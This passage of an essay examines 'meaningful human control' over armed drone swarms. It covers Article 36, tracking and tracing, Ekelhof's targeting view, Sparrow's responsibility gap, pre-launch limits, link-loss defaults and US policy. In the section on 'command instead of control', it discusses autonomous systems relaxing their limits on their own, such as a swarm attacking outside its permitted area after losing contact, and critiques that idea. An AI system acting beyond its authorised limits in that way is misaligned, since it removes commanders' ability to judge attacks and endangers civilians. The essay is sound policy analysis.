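The crew that shot down the Tornado had the authority to hold fire and about a minute to decide, but almost no independent evidence of what was approaching. Campaigners who want a rule against authority that exists only in form usually call for "meaningful human control", the standard that people must actually shape and answer for a use of force. Supporters disagree about what the standard requires, which matters a great deal for swarms because so much can happen between a person's decision and the explosion.

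### Article 36's four elements

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British organization that works on weapons law and policy. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, credit the group with putting the idea at the centre of the debate. In 2013 the British government was promising that weapons would always be under human control. But a 2011 Ministry of Defence paper had described a drone that searches an area and reports possible targets to a supervisor, and had called letting the drone fire by itself "only a small technical step". The ministry thought this would be legal if the software assessed the principles of the law properly.

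Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) objected that the government's promise of human control was too vague. A person would set some limits on even a fully autonomous weapon, so "human control" alone rules out very little. The group wanted meaningful control over each attack. The people planning it would need adequate information, including why the software had suggested a particular target. An operator would have to take a positive action to start the attack, and those responsible would have to answer for the result.

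Three years later, Article 36 (2016) expanded this into four elements:

1. Predictable, reliable and transparent technology. Users can understand how the weapon works and what it will do, and it fails without causing harm that they wanted to avoid.
2. Accurate information about the result the commander wants, the weapon and the place. This includes knowing which objects fit the target profile without being intended targets.
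3. Timely human judgment and action, with a way to step in if the weapon operates for a long time.
4. Accountability, which extends beyond the commander to the people who produce the weapon and supply the information.

All four are matters of degree, and Article 36 doesn't say how much of each is enough, but it does say what reduces control. In equally complex surroundings, a weapon that operates over a larger area or for longer is less predictable, because people and vehicles come and go and the commander's aims may change. A large area of open sea may still be easier to understand than a small area on land.

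Meaningful control also depends on what counts as one attack. Article 36 accepts that a single attack may involve several strikes on several objects, so one approval can cover more than one target. But a weapon may not go from one attack to the next without a new human judgment. The group fears that autonomy will gradually broaden the meaning of "attack" to cover a whole operation. Suppose a commander expects 50 strikes to kill two civilians in total and thinks this acceptable for destroying an enemy's artillery. If one strike on a truck of almost no military value is likely to cause both deaths, that strike would be excessive when judged alone.

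### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, wanted a definition that engineers could design for. They started from philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people are responsible for an action if the process behind it is their own and responds to reasons. Someone whose phobia keeps them indoors while a neighbour needs help in the street may see every reason to go out, but those reasons don't affect what they do. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven applied the theory to a person and a machine together and arrived at two conditions.

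The first condition, which they call tracking, is that the system's behaviour must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The system would also have to behave correctly if the facts were different. They describe image software that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. Software that had learned to recognize rocket launchers by the muddy fields around them would have the same fault, and might attack a tractor in a muddy field even after a week of correctly hitting launchers.

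The relevant reasons may belong to a designer, a legislator or a commander rather than the operator. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* explains that tracking comes in degrees. Tracking concerns how well the system's behaviour fits people's reasons more than whether anyone is steering.

The other condition is tracing. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must be able to understand what it can do, and must understand that others may hold them responsible for its effects. That person need not be in control at the last moment. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash, but we trace responsibility back to the decision to drink.

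Tracing can fail even when everyone means well. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume the commander is responsible for its use. The commander accepts that responsibility but has been poorly trained and overestimates what the weapon can do. Nobody both knows the weapon's limits and feels responsible for its use, so the weapon is outside meaningful human control.

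The theory also implies that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack may have meaningful control over it, since the weapon does what the commander wants and the commander understands it. Its proponents accept this odd consequence. In their view, meaningful control is necessary for an acceptable attack but can't guarantee one.

### Ekelhof and the targeting process

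Merel Ekelhof, who co-wrote the United Nations study of swarms, thinks much of this debate has the wrong focus. In the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons operationalizing meaningful human control* (2018), she observes that participants usually concentrate on the weapon and its operator at the moment of use, and that they assume people already control the weapons they use today. In *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019), she adds that nobody knows what meaningful human control means in practice.

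Her alternative starts from how armed forces choose targets. They find a possible target, fix its position, track it, decide how to attack it, engage it and assess the result. According to Longo's summary of her work, different people contribute at different steps, and no one has full control at any point, even without autonomous weapons. On this view, we should ask what people decide throughout the process, not just what the person at the trigger decides.

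Ekelhof's view fits the Tornado case well, since people could have corrected the computer's missile criteria long before the crew had to decide. Its weakness is that each person in a long process may assume somebody else has checked. It also describes where people make decisions, but isn't enough to determine how many of those decisions software can take over before people lose control.

Some defenders of meaningful human control share her wide view. An essay from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law defines human control as the whole set of structures people create to manage war. According to the essay, even the earliest version of the idea didn't require physical control of the weapon. A weapon that doesn't comply with those structures would be impermissible, though this test is demanding only if the rules are.

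### The accounts applied to a swarm

Suppose a commander sends ten armed drones to a valley and authorizes them to attack any rocket launcher they find there in the next 30 minutes. The swarm's software chooses the targets.

Article 36 would ask whether the commander had judged a specific military objective. If scouts had seen a battery of six launchers enter the valley an hour earlier, destroying that battery might count as one attack, even if nobody knew exactly where each launcher was. If the commander merely thought launchers might turn up, the software would be setting its own objectives, which Article 36 rules out.

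Tracking and tracing could in principle allow both versions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reject the view, which they attribute to the philosopher Peter Asaro among others, that a person must decide shortly before every attack. They would ask whether the software would recognize a launcher in all the conditions it might meet there, and hold fire if a family were sheltering beside it. They doubted that the systems of 2018 could do this on a battlefield without human supervision. Applying Ekelhof's approach would mean examining who found the battery, who checked the valley for civilians and who wrote the target profile.

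The main disagreement is whether software that acts on a person's reasons can stand in for that person's judgment. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven seem right that a late decision has no special value if it is a bad one. But their tracking condition is very hard to verify, because it concerns what the swarm would do in untested situations, and swarms can behave in ways their designers didn't expect. An inspector can check the size of an area and the length of a mission much more easily. This is a practical argument for Article 36's approach, even for people who find the philosophers' theory more convincing.

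Now suppose the enemy shoots down three of the drones. The other seven divide up the missing drones' search areas, and one of them strikes a vehicle that nobody has seen. The commander's approval covered the whole valley, so this was possible from the start, but the losses have also changed the swarm that the commander approved. If the lost drones carried the best cameras, the remaining ones may be worse at telling a launcher from a lorry. An auction based on travel time would still send the nearest drone, however poor its camera. A swarm could therefore meet the tracking condition at launch and fail it ten minutes later without any change to its software.

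To satisfy tracing, somebody would have to understand what the swarm could no longer do reliably after losing drones, though the commander wouldn't have to predict which drone would take over which area. One engineer may know how the auction works and another how the recognition software fails, but the result depends on both.

Ekelhof is less concerned about a commander never having seen the target, since commanders routinely rely on other people to find and track it. In this strike, software found, tracked and attacked the vehicle, and humans contributed only the target profile, the area and the time limit. Under her approach the strike isn't automatically unacceptable, but the commander had little to rely on.

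In another version, the drones send every proposed target to an operator, who approves each one in a second. The operator is probably accepting whatever the software proposes, because the volunteers in the radar experiment needed at least nine seconds to judge an object. Article 36 would find a positive action here but no timely judgment. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* likewise argues that merely requiring an operator in the "kill chain" is too loose, because operators often have little time and information.

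The click matters less in Ekelhof's account. A one-second confirmation would be a harmless last step if analysts had already spent an hour on each target, but dangerous if they had worked carelessly because they expected the operator to catch their mistakes. For Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, the click adds no control unless the operator would have refused a bad target, and they could accept a well-designed system without it. The click would therefore not be enough under any of the three accounts, but only Article 36 insists on a human action at roughly this point.

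### Conditions for effective supervision

Longo also argues that meaningful control depends on conditions rather than on a person's presence. Drawing on earlier research, the report lists four requirements for effective oversight: the power to affect the outcome, access to the necessary information, self-control and appropriate intentions. The one-second operator has the power to refuse a target but can't take in the information. A supervisor with excellent video and a jammed radio has the opposite problem. Exhaustion could deprive an operator of self-control even if the screen and the radio both worked.

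Meaningful human control doesn't require a person to direct every drone. Longo would leave navigation, mapping and searching to software, while people and institutions would control the mission's purpose and boundaries, morally significant classifications and the review afterwards. Operators should also be able to challenge what the system reports, for example when an input looks unreliable. A "reject" button is a poor way to do this if the operator can't tell the software, or anyone else, what was wrong.

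The report reviews other people's work, mainly about disaster response, and did not test these conditions on military swarms. Still, the conditions are consistent with the experiments on automation bias and workload.

### What people can judge before launch

Like the ICRC, the group Article 36 holds that people must apply the law of armed conflict themselves. Software that fires at the heat pattern of an armoured vehicle carries out a process rather than applying the rule of distinction. The group reads Additional Protocol I, a treaty on the conduct of war, as requiring people to judge each attack on a specific military objective in the circumstances at the time.

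Some of the work can be finished long before launch, but later events can undo it.

| Duty | What people can judge before launch | What can overturn the judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Whether the target profile fits only military objects in that area | A similar civilian vehicle arrives, or soldiers surrender |
| Proportionality | Whether the advantage justifies the civilian harm expected at that time | Civilians come close, or the target loses its military value |
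| Precautions | Which weapon, hour and area would put civilians at least risk | New information arrives, or the link fails and nobody can cancel |

These judgments go out of date at different rates. A target identified as a railway bridge will still be one next month, and its military importance may last for weeks, but a passenger train can reach it in minutes. The approval is valid only until one of the judgments behind it no longer holds.

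A simple calculation shows why area and time matter so much. Suppose there are no civilians in the valley when the commander approves the attack. Civilian vehicles then arrive at random, one every ten minutes on average. The chance that none has arrived after t minutes is:

P = e^(−t/10)

That gives 82% after two minutes, 37% after ten and 5% after 30. If the approval covered twice the area and therefore twice the traffic, the ten-minute chance would fall from 37% to 14%, the same as if the time had doubled. On a desert track with one vehicle a day, the chance would still be 98% after 30 minutes. These numbers are invented, and an arriving car is not necessarily in danger. Even so, no single expiry time could suit every place, and an approval for a small area can reasonably last longer.

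Proportionality is the hardest duty to settle in advance. The British paper of 2011 treated it as a difficult problem for a machine. Article 36 replied that it has no solution, because the law doesn't fix a point at which civilian harm becomes excessive and a person has to make a moral judgment. A commander can avoid some of these judgments by forbidding any strike when another vehicle is near the target. The software then only has to detect the vehicle, not weigh lives against military advantage. The commander would have to forgo some legitimate targets, and the rule works only if the software reliably detects what it should avoid.

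### Whether anyone would be responsible

If a swarm kills civilians by mistake, there may be nobody whom it would be fair to blame. The philosopher Robert Sparrow made this argument in a 2007 article called "Killer Robots". In outline, it runs:

1. Fighting a war justly requires that someone can fairly bear responsibility for the deaths it causes.
2. The designers are not responsible if they warned users that the weapon might choose wrongly, and if its choices went beyond what they had programmed.
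3. The commander is not responsible if orders didn't determine the weapon's choice and the commander couldn't predict it.
4. The machine can't be responsible, because punishing it would make no sense.
5. There is no other suitable person.

Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical. He was thinking of machines much more independent than today's drones, so his argument applies less well to a swarm that only compares travel times. Still, the third premise has some force because swarms can behave in unexpected ways as a group.

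One reply to that premise draws on the drunk driver, who couldn't predict the crash either but chose to take the risk. A commander who releases a swarm near a town without finding out how it behaves after losses could deserve blame for that choice. If the manufacturer had concealed the problem, the manufacturer would deserve the blame instead, and the second premise would be false. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a similar reply by the legal scholar Mark Roorda, who argues that proper targeting procedures keep responsibility with the commander.

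They don't find it sufficient, because a procedure can assign a duty that nobody can perform. They cite the former war-crimes prosecutor Dan Saxon, who listed what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon, including whether it can comply with the law in that particular place, whether an enemy could tamper with it, how well its operators are trained and whether staff could switch it off immediately. A general who honestly tried to assess all this and got it wrong would be hard to blame fairly.

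Another reply challenges the first premise. An ordinary missile can veer off course because of a fault that no reasonable inspection would have found. Nobody is to blame, but we don't conclude that all missiles are immoral. Sparrow could answer that such a fault is an exception, whereas a weapon built to select its own targets is working as designed when it selects one. That distinction is reasonable, but it supports only the weaker conclusion that rare errors are easier to tolerate than frequent ones.

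Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, deny that there is a gap in responsibility. They argue that people always make a series of decisions before a weapon goes into use, so a chain of responsibility always exists. This shows that many people contributed to the outcome, but not that any of them deserves blame for it. Longo describes how everyone in such a chain can point to someone else: designers say they built only an early framework, testers say the system met its requirements, and operators say it acted autonomously.

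Longo also adopts a division of the problem into four gaps. There may be nobody to blame, nobody who can explain a decision, no public explanation, or nobody with enough awareness, ability and motivation to prevent the harm. A government can close some of these gaps and leave others open. The Tornado inquiry, for example, gave the public a detailed explanation without putting all the blame on the crew. The last gap matters most to the people on the ground, because closing it could keep them alive. Longo suggests assigning duties beforehand according to what each person can do. Interface engineers would be responsible for showing uncertainty, operators for stepping in, commanders for the mission's aims, and the organization for training.

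Sparrow identifies a real danger that arises when no one has been given both the knowledge and the authority to prevent a mistake, but his argument doesn't establish that responsibility must disappear.

### The case against the term

Critics complain first that "meaningful" is vague. Definitions differ even on what humans should control. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) refers to control over selecting and engaging targets, whereas Article 36 refers to control over individual attacks, which may each involve selecting many targets. Article 36 replies that the word is meant to start a negotiation, and that alternatives are just as vague, including "appropriate" in the United States' preferred phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment". This is a good answer for diplomats, but it doesn't help an officer who has to apply the standard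 immediately. Still, the law already forbids "excessive" civilian harm without defining the term, so vagueness alone can't disqualify a rule.

Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway* makes a different criticism, that listing information as an element adds nothing to the law because commanders must already gather information about the target, the place and the weapon's effects. That seems correct, but Article 36 does add a limit on how much a single judgment can cover. Without that limit, the duty to gather information could apply to an entire district for a whole day.

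The standard may also rule out weapons that few people object to. Just Security's *Defining Meaningful Human Control* gives the example of a fighter pilot who has seconds to decide whether to fire at an enemy too far away to see. The essay counts this as meaningful control, even though the pilot relies entirely on sensors, and a definition that excluded it would be hard to defend. But the example doesn't show that an operator who approves a target every second has meaningful control. A pilot usually knows a good deal about the airspace before the engagement and has one decision to make, while the operator may face a hundred unfamiliar objects in a row.

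### Command instead of control

Hepworth and colleagues proposed in April 2026 that armed forces should replace "control" with "command". They base this on mission command, in which commanders state their intent and set limits, and subordinates decide how to carry it out. They argue that constant supervision needs a radio link that an enemy can jam, and that it wastes the speed armed forces want from autonomy. They add that discussions in Geneva have already moved to the wording "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In their scheme, a machine could also divide its mission and delegate the parts to other machines, which is close to what a swarm does.

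Hepworth and colleagues illustrate the idea with a fictional ground vehicle evacuating a wounded soldier. The commander tells it to report, with a recommendation, if a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the only suitable detour adds 7%. The vehicle's message fails to get through, so it takes the detour, and the commander approves once contact returns. They present this as the kind of initiative a good human subordinate would show.

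Most people would probably want the vehicle to keep going. An armed swarm in the same position might find a launcher just outside its permitted area, lose contact and attack because the commander intended to destroy launchers. Approval afterwards would not help anyone killed by mistake. A commander needs to know where the swarm will attack to judge whether the attack is lawful, and can't know that if software may relax the limits whenever the mission seems to require it.

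The comparison with subordinates also fails on responsibility, because human subordinates can refuse an unlawful order and be punished for a crime. Hepworth and colleagues accept that mutual trust, a central principle of mission command, can't exist between a person and a machine, but they think a commander's confidence in a tested machine can be sufficient within set limits. That may be true when the machine is driving a casualty to hospital, but it is much less clear when the machine is choosing whom to attack.

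Their criticism of constant supervision is sound, but it doesn't refute any of the accounts of control considered here. Article 36 asks for the possibility of timely intervention when a weapon operates for a long time, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow considerable distance between the person and the attack. Hepworth and colleagues report that existing definitions share four features: trained and informed users, an effective way to intervene, tested and predictable technology, and accountability. A careful commander would want most of these under either name. The difference matters in practice when the mission conflicts with a limit and nobody can reach the commander. The fictional vehicle carries on, whereas the American directive would require a weapon to stop or get further input if it couldn't finish an attack within the intended time and area.

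## Limits set before launch

An armed swarm, unlike the fictional evacuation vehicle, would need limits that its software can't relax after launch. Where people can't judge each attack in time, they would decide before launch what the swarm may attack, where, for how long and how often.

Armed forces already limit how they use most autonomous weapons. According to the ICRC, they typically use them only against missiles and other projectiles, radars and warships, and mostly where there are no civilians or where barriers keep civilians out. Many of these weapons stay fixed in one place, and a person supervises almost all of them in real time. A swarm that hunts vehicles on land has few of these advantages, so its safe use depends more on the limits set before launch.

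### The same software in two places

In a hypothetical area with 10 military and 100 civilian vehicles, a swarm's software correctly identifies 90% of the military vehicles and misidentifies 2% of the civilian ones as military. If the swarm examines every vehicle once and attacks all those it classifies as military, we should expect 9 correct attacks and 2 wrong ones, so about 18% of the attacks would be wrong.

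With only 10 civilian vehicles in the area, we should expect 0.2 wrong attacks, about 2% of the total. The software hasn't changed. In general:

share of wrong attacks = (f × C) ÷ (f × C + r × M)

Here C and M are the numbers of civilian and military vehicles, f is the fraction of civilian vehicles that the software mistakes for military ones, and r is the fraction of military vehicles it recognizes. A manufacturer can measure f and r, but the commander has to estimate C and M for the place where the swarm would be used. Without that estimate, the commander can't tell from the accuracy figures whether the swarm is fit to use there.

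Using this swarm in the crowded area without human checks would be very hard to defend, because the chance of at least one wrong attack there is 87%. The emptier area is a closer case than the 2% figure alone would make it seem, because the chance is still 18% (1 − 0.98¹⁰) and the vehicle could be a full bus.

The numbers can also change after launch. Each row of this table uses the same software.

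| Vehicles in the area | Correct attacks | Wrong attacks | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 military, 10 civilian at launch | 9 | 0.2 | 2% |
| 60 more civilian vehicles arrive | 9 | 1.4 | 13% |
| 8 military vehicles leave instead | 1.8 | 0.2 | 10% |
| All the military vehicles leave | 0 | 0.2 | 100% |

In the last two rows, no civilian has moved and the swarm is no more likely to hit a civilian vehicle than before, but an attack would achieve much less.

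The swarm's success has a similar effect. After one pass over the crowded area, about 1 military and 98 civilian vehicles remain. If the swarm examined them again from new angles, with a new chance of error each time, it would make on average 0.9 correct attacks and about 2 wrong ones, so more than two thirds of the attacks on that pass would be wrong.

The ICRC says commanders must allow for changes they can reasonably foresee between activation and strike. A commander who knows that tomorrow is market day would have to factor in tomorrow's traffic, even if the road is empty now.

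### Area and duration

An area limit confines the swarm to a box on the map. When the US Air Force began testing Perdix drones, it asked for a flight plan for each one, although they chose their own paths in flight. According to Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, planners had to get used to specifying a box instead. Air forces already used boxes for missions in which a crew searches an area for targets that another aircraft will strike.

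Military planners, however, draw boxes largely to stop units from duplicating each other's work or firing on their own side. A box that keeps aircraft apart may still contain a village. To protect civilians, the commander has to draw the box where there are few of them, even if that leaves out a road the enemy uses.

A geographic limit also depends on an accurate estimate of the drone's position. If a fault or a false satellite signal throws the estimate off by a kilometre, the drone can fly over a nearby village while its navigation system still places it inside the permitted area. A safety margin inside the boundary helps with small errors but not with one that large.

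Time limits are easier to enforce than limits that depend on a radio, because a drone can check its own clock. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2020), a study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the International Committee of the Red Cross, notes that an autonomous weapon may use force hours, weeks or even months after someone activates it. The right time limit depends on how quickly conditions in the area change rather than on battery life.

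When the time limit runs out, the drones must stop attacking, but they still carry their warheads. Verbruggen (2019), in *The Question of Swarms Control*, expects the enemy to shoot down some drones in any swarm attack and warns that unexploded ones could kill civilians afterwards. The ICRC therefore wants autonomous weapons to destroy or disarm themselves where necessary.

The ICRC (2022) said that limits on duration, area and scale should enable human judgement about "a specific attack". That is a useful test of the area assigned to a swarm, which is probably too large if the commander can't say what attack it is for, beyond destroying whatever turns up.

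### Target profile and number of attacks

The safest target profiles describe objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. Other objects, such as an ordinary lorry carrying ammunition, become military targets only through their use. The ICRC considers generalized profiles ill-suited to these objects because their status depends on context. A cautious commander would leave lorries out of the profile and accept that some ammunition will get through.

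A stricter profile can also reduce mistakes about tanks. Suppose it lowers the share of military vehicles recognized from 90% to 70%, and the share of civilian vehicles mistaken for military ones from 2% to 0.5%. In the crowded area, the swarm would then make an average of 7 correct attacks and 0.5 wrong ones, so about 7% of its attacks would be wrong instead of 18%. The commander would give up two of nine correct attacks to avoid three quarters of the wrong ones.

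It matters whether commanders or designers set the profile. In Verbruggen's comparison of two air-defence systems, commanders of Aegis ships write specific rules for each mission, while Patriot operators choose from pre-programmed modes. The overly broad criteria that matched the British Tornado were pre-programmed. Verbruggen expects swarm operators to choose mostly from "playbooks" of prepared tactics, which reflect the designers' intentions more than the operators'. A playbook that works in a desert could be dangerous in a town, so commanders would need to be able to narrow it.

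Profiles also fail when an enemy uses decoys, or when civilian objects look too much like military ones. Article 36's *Target profiles* (2020) proposes prohibiting systems that can change the conditions under which they apply force, and systems whose conditions people can't effectively understand.

A commander can also limit the number of attacks. With a limit of five in the crowded area, we should expect about 0.9 wrong attacks instead of 2. The share of wrong attacks stays at about 18%, because the limit doesn't make the software better at choosing targets. The limit is most useful when the software repeats an error. If the software mistakes a common delivery van for a rocket launcher, the swarm stops after five vans instead of fifty.

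A cap on the number of attacks is harder to enforce in a swarm than a time limit, because the drones have to share the count. If a swarm limited to five attacks splits into two groups that can't communicate, each group might make five. Designers could prevent this by giving five drones permission for one attack each, but the swarm would lose a permission if it lost a drone that hadn't used its own.

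### Defence only, and objects but not people

A defence-only limit allows attacks only on things that approach a protected place. This works well for a ship's gun such as Phalanx. It works less well for a swarm that protects a convoy, because the defended zone moves with the convoy, perhaps into a street full of traffic. A car that approaches too fast may carry a bomb, or its driver may not have noticed the soldiers. Defensive weapons have made fatal mistakes before, as when Patriot batteries killed friendly aircrew.

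Limiting a weapon to objects rules out target profiles of people. The ICRC wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly, partly because a person's legal protection can change very quickly, for example when a soldier surrenders. SIPRI adds that when a weapon acts on a profile, its user can't choose to hold fire, even out of mercy the law doesn't require. Training the software to recognize a white flag would not restore that choice.

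This limit is weaker than it sounds because it controls what triggers an attack but not who dies in it. A tank's crew, for example, may be climbing out to surrender when the drone arrives. SIPRI notes that similar ethical concerns arise for people in or near vehicles and buildings. The strictest version would allow attacks only on uninhabited military objects, such as missiles, rockets and other drones. This would address much of the ethical objection, but it would also rule out most of the ground attacks for which armies want swarms.

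### When the link fails

Civilian engineers have long had to plan for losing control of a robot. The ICRC (2019) observes that standards for industrial robots, autopilots and self-driving cars set strict requirements for human supervision and for deactivation or a fail-safe. A factory robot can usually just stop, but a drone that stops its motors in flight falls on whatever is below it.

The drone should not go on selecting new targets. It could instead circle, fly home, land or disarm its warhead, but none of these is safe everywhere. Landing with a live warhead leaves a hazard for whoever finds it, and flying home brings the warhead back towards friendly soldiers. Planners therefore have to choose the default for each mission.

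They also have to decide how long a silence counts as a lost link. In the outdoor flights of 30 quadcopters, the researchers allowed for radio outages of about a second, so a rule that reacted to every gap would keep ending the mission. The operator of Swarmer's system may transmit only once a minute. If that swarm waited for two missed transmissions, it would be unsupervised for two minutes, in which time a drone flying at 20 metres per second covers 2.4 kilometres.

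A swarm can also lose contact unevenly, so that one drone still receives the operator's signal while another receives only its neighbour's. Relaying the operator's messages keeps more drones under control, but an order to stop takes longer to reach the last of them. Even after the order arrives, the drones need time to coordinate their response. Verbruggen cites researchers who think it might be difficult to abort a mission at all once the swarm begins to behave dangerously, which is a good reason not to depend on a stop order alone.

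### Saving human time for the hardest decisions

Limits can also support human judgement during the mission instead of replacing it, by reducing the number of decisions until a person has time to make them properly. In staged approval, the swarm can search on its own but needs a person's approval before it attacks.

CODE, a DARPA program, used a group of uncrewed vehicles, although its manager didn't consider it a swarm. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli report that the vehicles recommended actions, and a supervisor could approve them, reject them or tell the group to collect more data. The last option is important because a supervisor who isn't sure doesn't have to guess.

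In the crowded area, a person who spent 12 seconds on each of the 110 vehicles would need 22 minutes. Checking only the 11 that the software classes as military would take just over two minutes. If the person rejected three quarters of the software's mistakes and one in ten of the real targets, 8.1 correct attacks and 0.5 wrong ones would remain, and the share of wrong attacks would fall from 18% to about 6%. These rejection rates are invented, and achieving them would require the person to examine each image. Someone who approved everything would leave the share at 18%, and so might a careful person who saw only the same blurred image that the software misclassified.

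Group approval can save more time, but approving a group of drones is different from approving a group of targets. In an example from Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, an operator chooses a target and authorizes the whole swarm to attack it. The swarm then picks which drone to send, based on factors such as distance and payload. This gives up less human judgement than approving many targets at once. Even so, an operator with two minutes could reasonably approve a column of tanks in one decision and spend the remaining time on three vehicles parked beside houses.

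A commander can also build in pauses by having permission to attack lapse after, say, ten minutes or three attacks unless a person renews it. Jamming the link would then soon end the attack, instead of letting it continue as it would if the swarm relied on a stop button. During the pause, a person can also check what has changed, such as whether civilians have arrived, whether the drones with the best cameras are still flying, and whether enough military vehicles remain to justify another pass.

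Renewal risks becoming another of the on-screen prompts Longo warns about, especially if it appears every ten minutes for six hours. It may work better for the swarm to pause when something important happens, such as the loss of a quarter of its drones, with a time limit as a fallback in case it fails to detect a change.

### Testing the whole swarm

Limits protect people only if the swarm stays within them. Tests of single drones can't establish that it will, because new behaviour can emerge when drones interact. The number of possible situations also grows enormously with the size of the swarm. If each drone is searching, approaching, attacking or returning, 10 drones can be in about a million combinations of these states (4¹⁰), and 20 drones in about a trillion.

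Testers can't try every possible case, and repeating a test may not give the same result. Programmers add some randomness so that the drones don't all do the same thing at once, which also makes errors hard to reproduce.

A swarm that stays within its limits in every test may still break them in use. If a swarm broke one of its limits in 3% of missions, it would still have about a 5% chance of completing 100 test missions without a breach (0.97¹⁰⁰). To rule out a rate of 0.3% with the same confidence, testers would need about 1,000 clean missions. The results would also apply only to conditions like those tested. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli want tests in realistic, changing surroundings that take account of enemy action and the consequences of people losing control. According to Verbruggen, most swarm tests in 2019 still took place in simulations or tightly controlled laboratories.

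Well-chosen limits make testing easier. Each drone can check its own position and clock before attacking, and engineers can verify that check separately from the software that coordinates the swarm. A shared cap on attacks is harder to verify because it depends on messages between drones.

The way people command the swarm also affects how far tests can predict its behaviour. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli judge that swarms which choose from a library of programmed behaviours can be more predictable than swarms that work out for themselves how to carry out a broad order. But a library may contain nothing suitable for a situation its designers didn't expect. They suggest that planners might prioritise speed and resilience when overwhelming air defences, and predictability when attacking less protected targets.

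Software updates can invalidate these results. According to Verbruggen, engineers typically get the group behaviour they want by making small changes to the algorithms and running repeated experiments, so another small change could presumably spoil it. Retesting the whole swarm after an update therefore seems prudent, including with some drones still running the old version.

An update can help a swarm recognize more military vehicles but also make it mistake more civilian vehicles for military ones. Suppose it raises the share of military vehicles recognized from 90% to 95%, and the share of civilian vehicles mistaken for military from 2% to 3%. In an area with 10 military and 100 civilian vehicles, the updated swarm would make, on average, 9.5 correct attacks and 3 wrong ones. The share of attacks that were wrong would rise from 18% to 24%, even though the developer could truthfully say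 that the new version finds more targets.

If a weapon's software keeps learning after activation, the version making the decisions is no longer the one that was tested. The ICRC warns that such changes can prevent users from understanding or predicting the weapon's effects, and may make the weapon indiscriminate by nature.

### Objections and replies

Limits reduce a swarm's military value. A small permitted area may not contain the launcher, a short mission may end before the launcher appears, and a strict target profile misses some real targets. But an army also benefits from limits. SIPRI notes that forces need predictable weapons to protect their own personnel and to keep attacks in line with the wider plan. In 2020 it judged that unsupervised autonomous weapons were safe and reliable only in highly predictable or controllable places, and in unambiguous situations where the enemy can't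 use decoys. Recognition software has improved since, but decoys and crowded streets still make mistakes more likely.

Some critics think limits set before launch are not enough. *Operationalising human control*, an essay on the military-affairs site Grounded Curiosity, argues that human input at earlier stages can't replace control while the weapon is in use, and that autonomous systems may have to operate at human speed. Verbruggen also considers some control after launch necessary, because a swarm can do far more after launch than a munition can. They seem to be right about attacks on vehicles among civilians, because no calculation made at launch can show who has driven into the area since. But insisting on human speed against incoming missiles could mean having no defence at all.

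An enemy may also exploit a safe default. If a swarm stops attacking when it loses contact, a jammer can protect a whole base. To limit this, the default could let a drone finish its attack on a radar that an officer had already selected, as the 2012 American directive allowed, but not look for a new target. Jamming would then protect only the targets that nobody had selected in time. An enemy could also exploit a swarm that keeps hunting without contact, by cutting the link and then offering it decoys, with nobody watching who might notice.

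The objection that commanders will loosen limits under pressure is harder to answer. An officer whose soldiers are under fire has good reason to expand the area where drones may attack. The ICRC reports a recent trend towards looser limits on where, and against what, armed forces may use autonomous weapons. The Dutch peace organization PAX warns that "human approval can easily be removed". Longo describes how early design choices and working habits become standard procedure, so an exception made under pressure might become the normal setting.

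SIPRI distinguishes controls on a weapon's design from controls on where it operates and how people interact with it. Design limits are probably the hardest to loosen in the field, because a commander can't simply switch on a target profile for people if the software doesn't have one. But the Tornado case shows the drawback of leaving too much to designers, who can't foresee the conditions of every war.

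One compromise would let commanders tighten any limit immediately but require a senior officer away from the fighting to approve loosening one, with a record of who asked and why. This might restrain an officer acting in haste, but a government could still loosen the limits on all its swarms, which is one reason the ICRC wants those limits in a treaty.

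## National policy and the negotiations on a treaty

A government can remove the limits it sets on its own swarms, which is why the ICRC and many states want a treaty. No treaty yet deals specifically with autonomous weapons, but international humanitarian law already applies to them, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out.

International humanitarian law doesn't say how much of an attack may be left to software, or how long a weapon may search for targets. States also have different treaty obligations. The United States, Israel and Türkiye never joined Additional Protocol I, which sets out the precautions an attacker must take, although some of its rules bind them as customary law. Most of the detail about human control therefore comes from national policy.

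### The American standard and its exemptions

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, requires that a weapon's design let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive sets no minimum level. American officials have said this is deliberate, because the appropriate level differs between weapons and situations. Commanders don't have to judge each target, since they can also exercise judgment by deciding where, when and why to use the weapon.

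The procedure is more definite than the standard. An autonomous weapon needs approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. Four kinds of weapon are exempt:

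- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode
- supervised weapons that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, and select only objects as targets
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles on operations, with the same restriction to objects
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as jammers.

A swarm that attacks six tanks chosen by an operator needs no senior review, as long as its software has no mode for finding its own targets. A swarm that searches a valley and attacks any tank it finds needs both senior reviews. Interceptor drones that defend a base under human supervision are exempt, which fits the strong case for automatic defence against uncrewed weapons.

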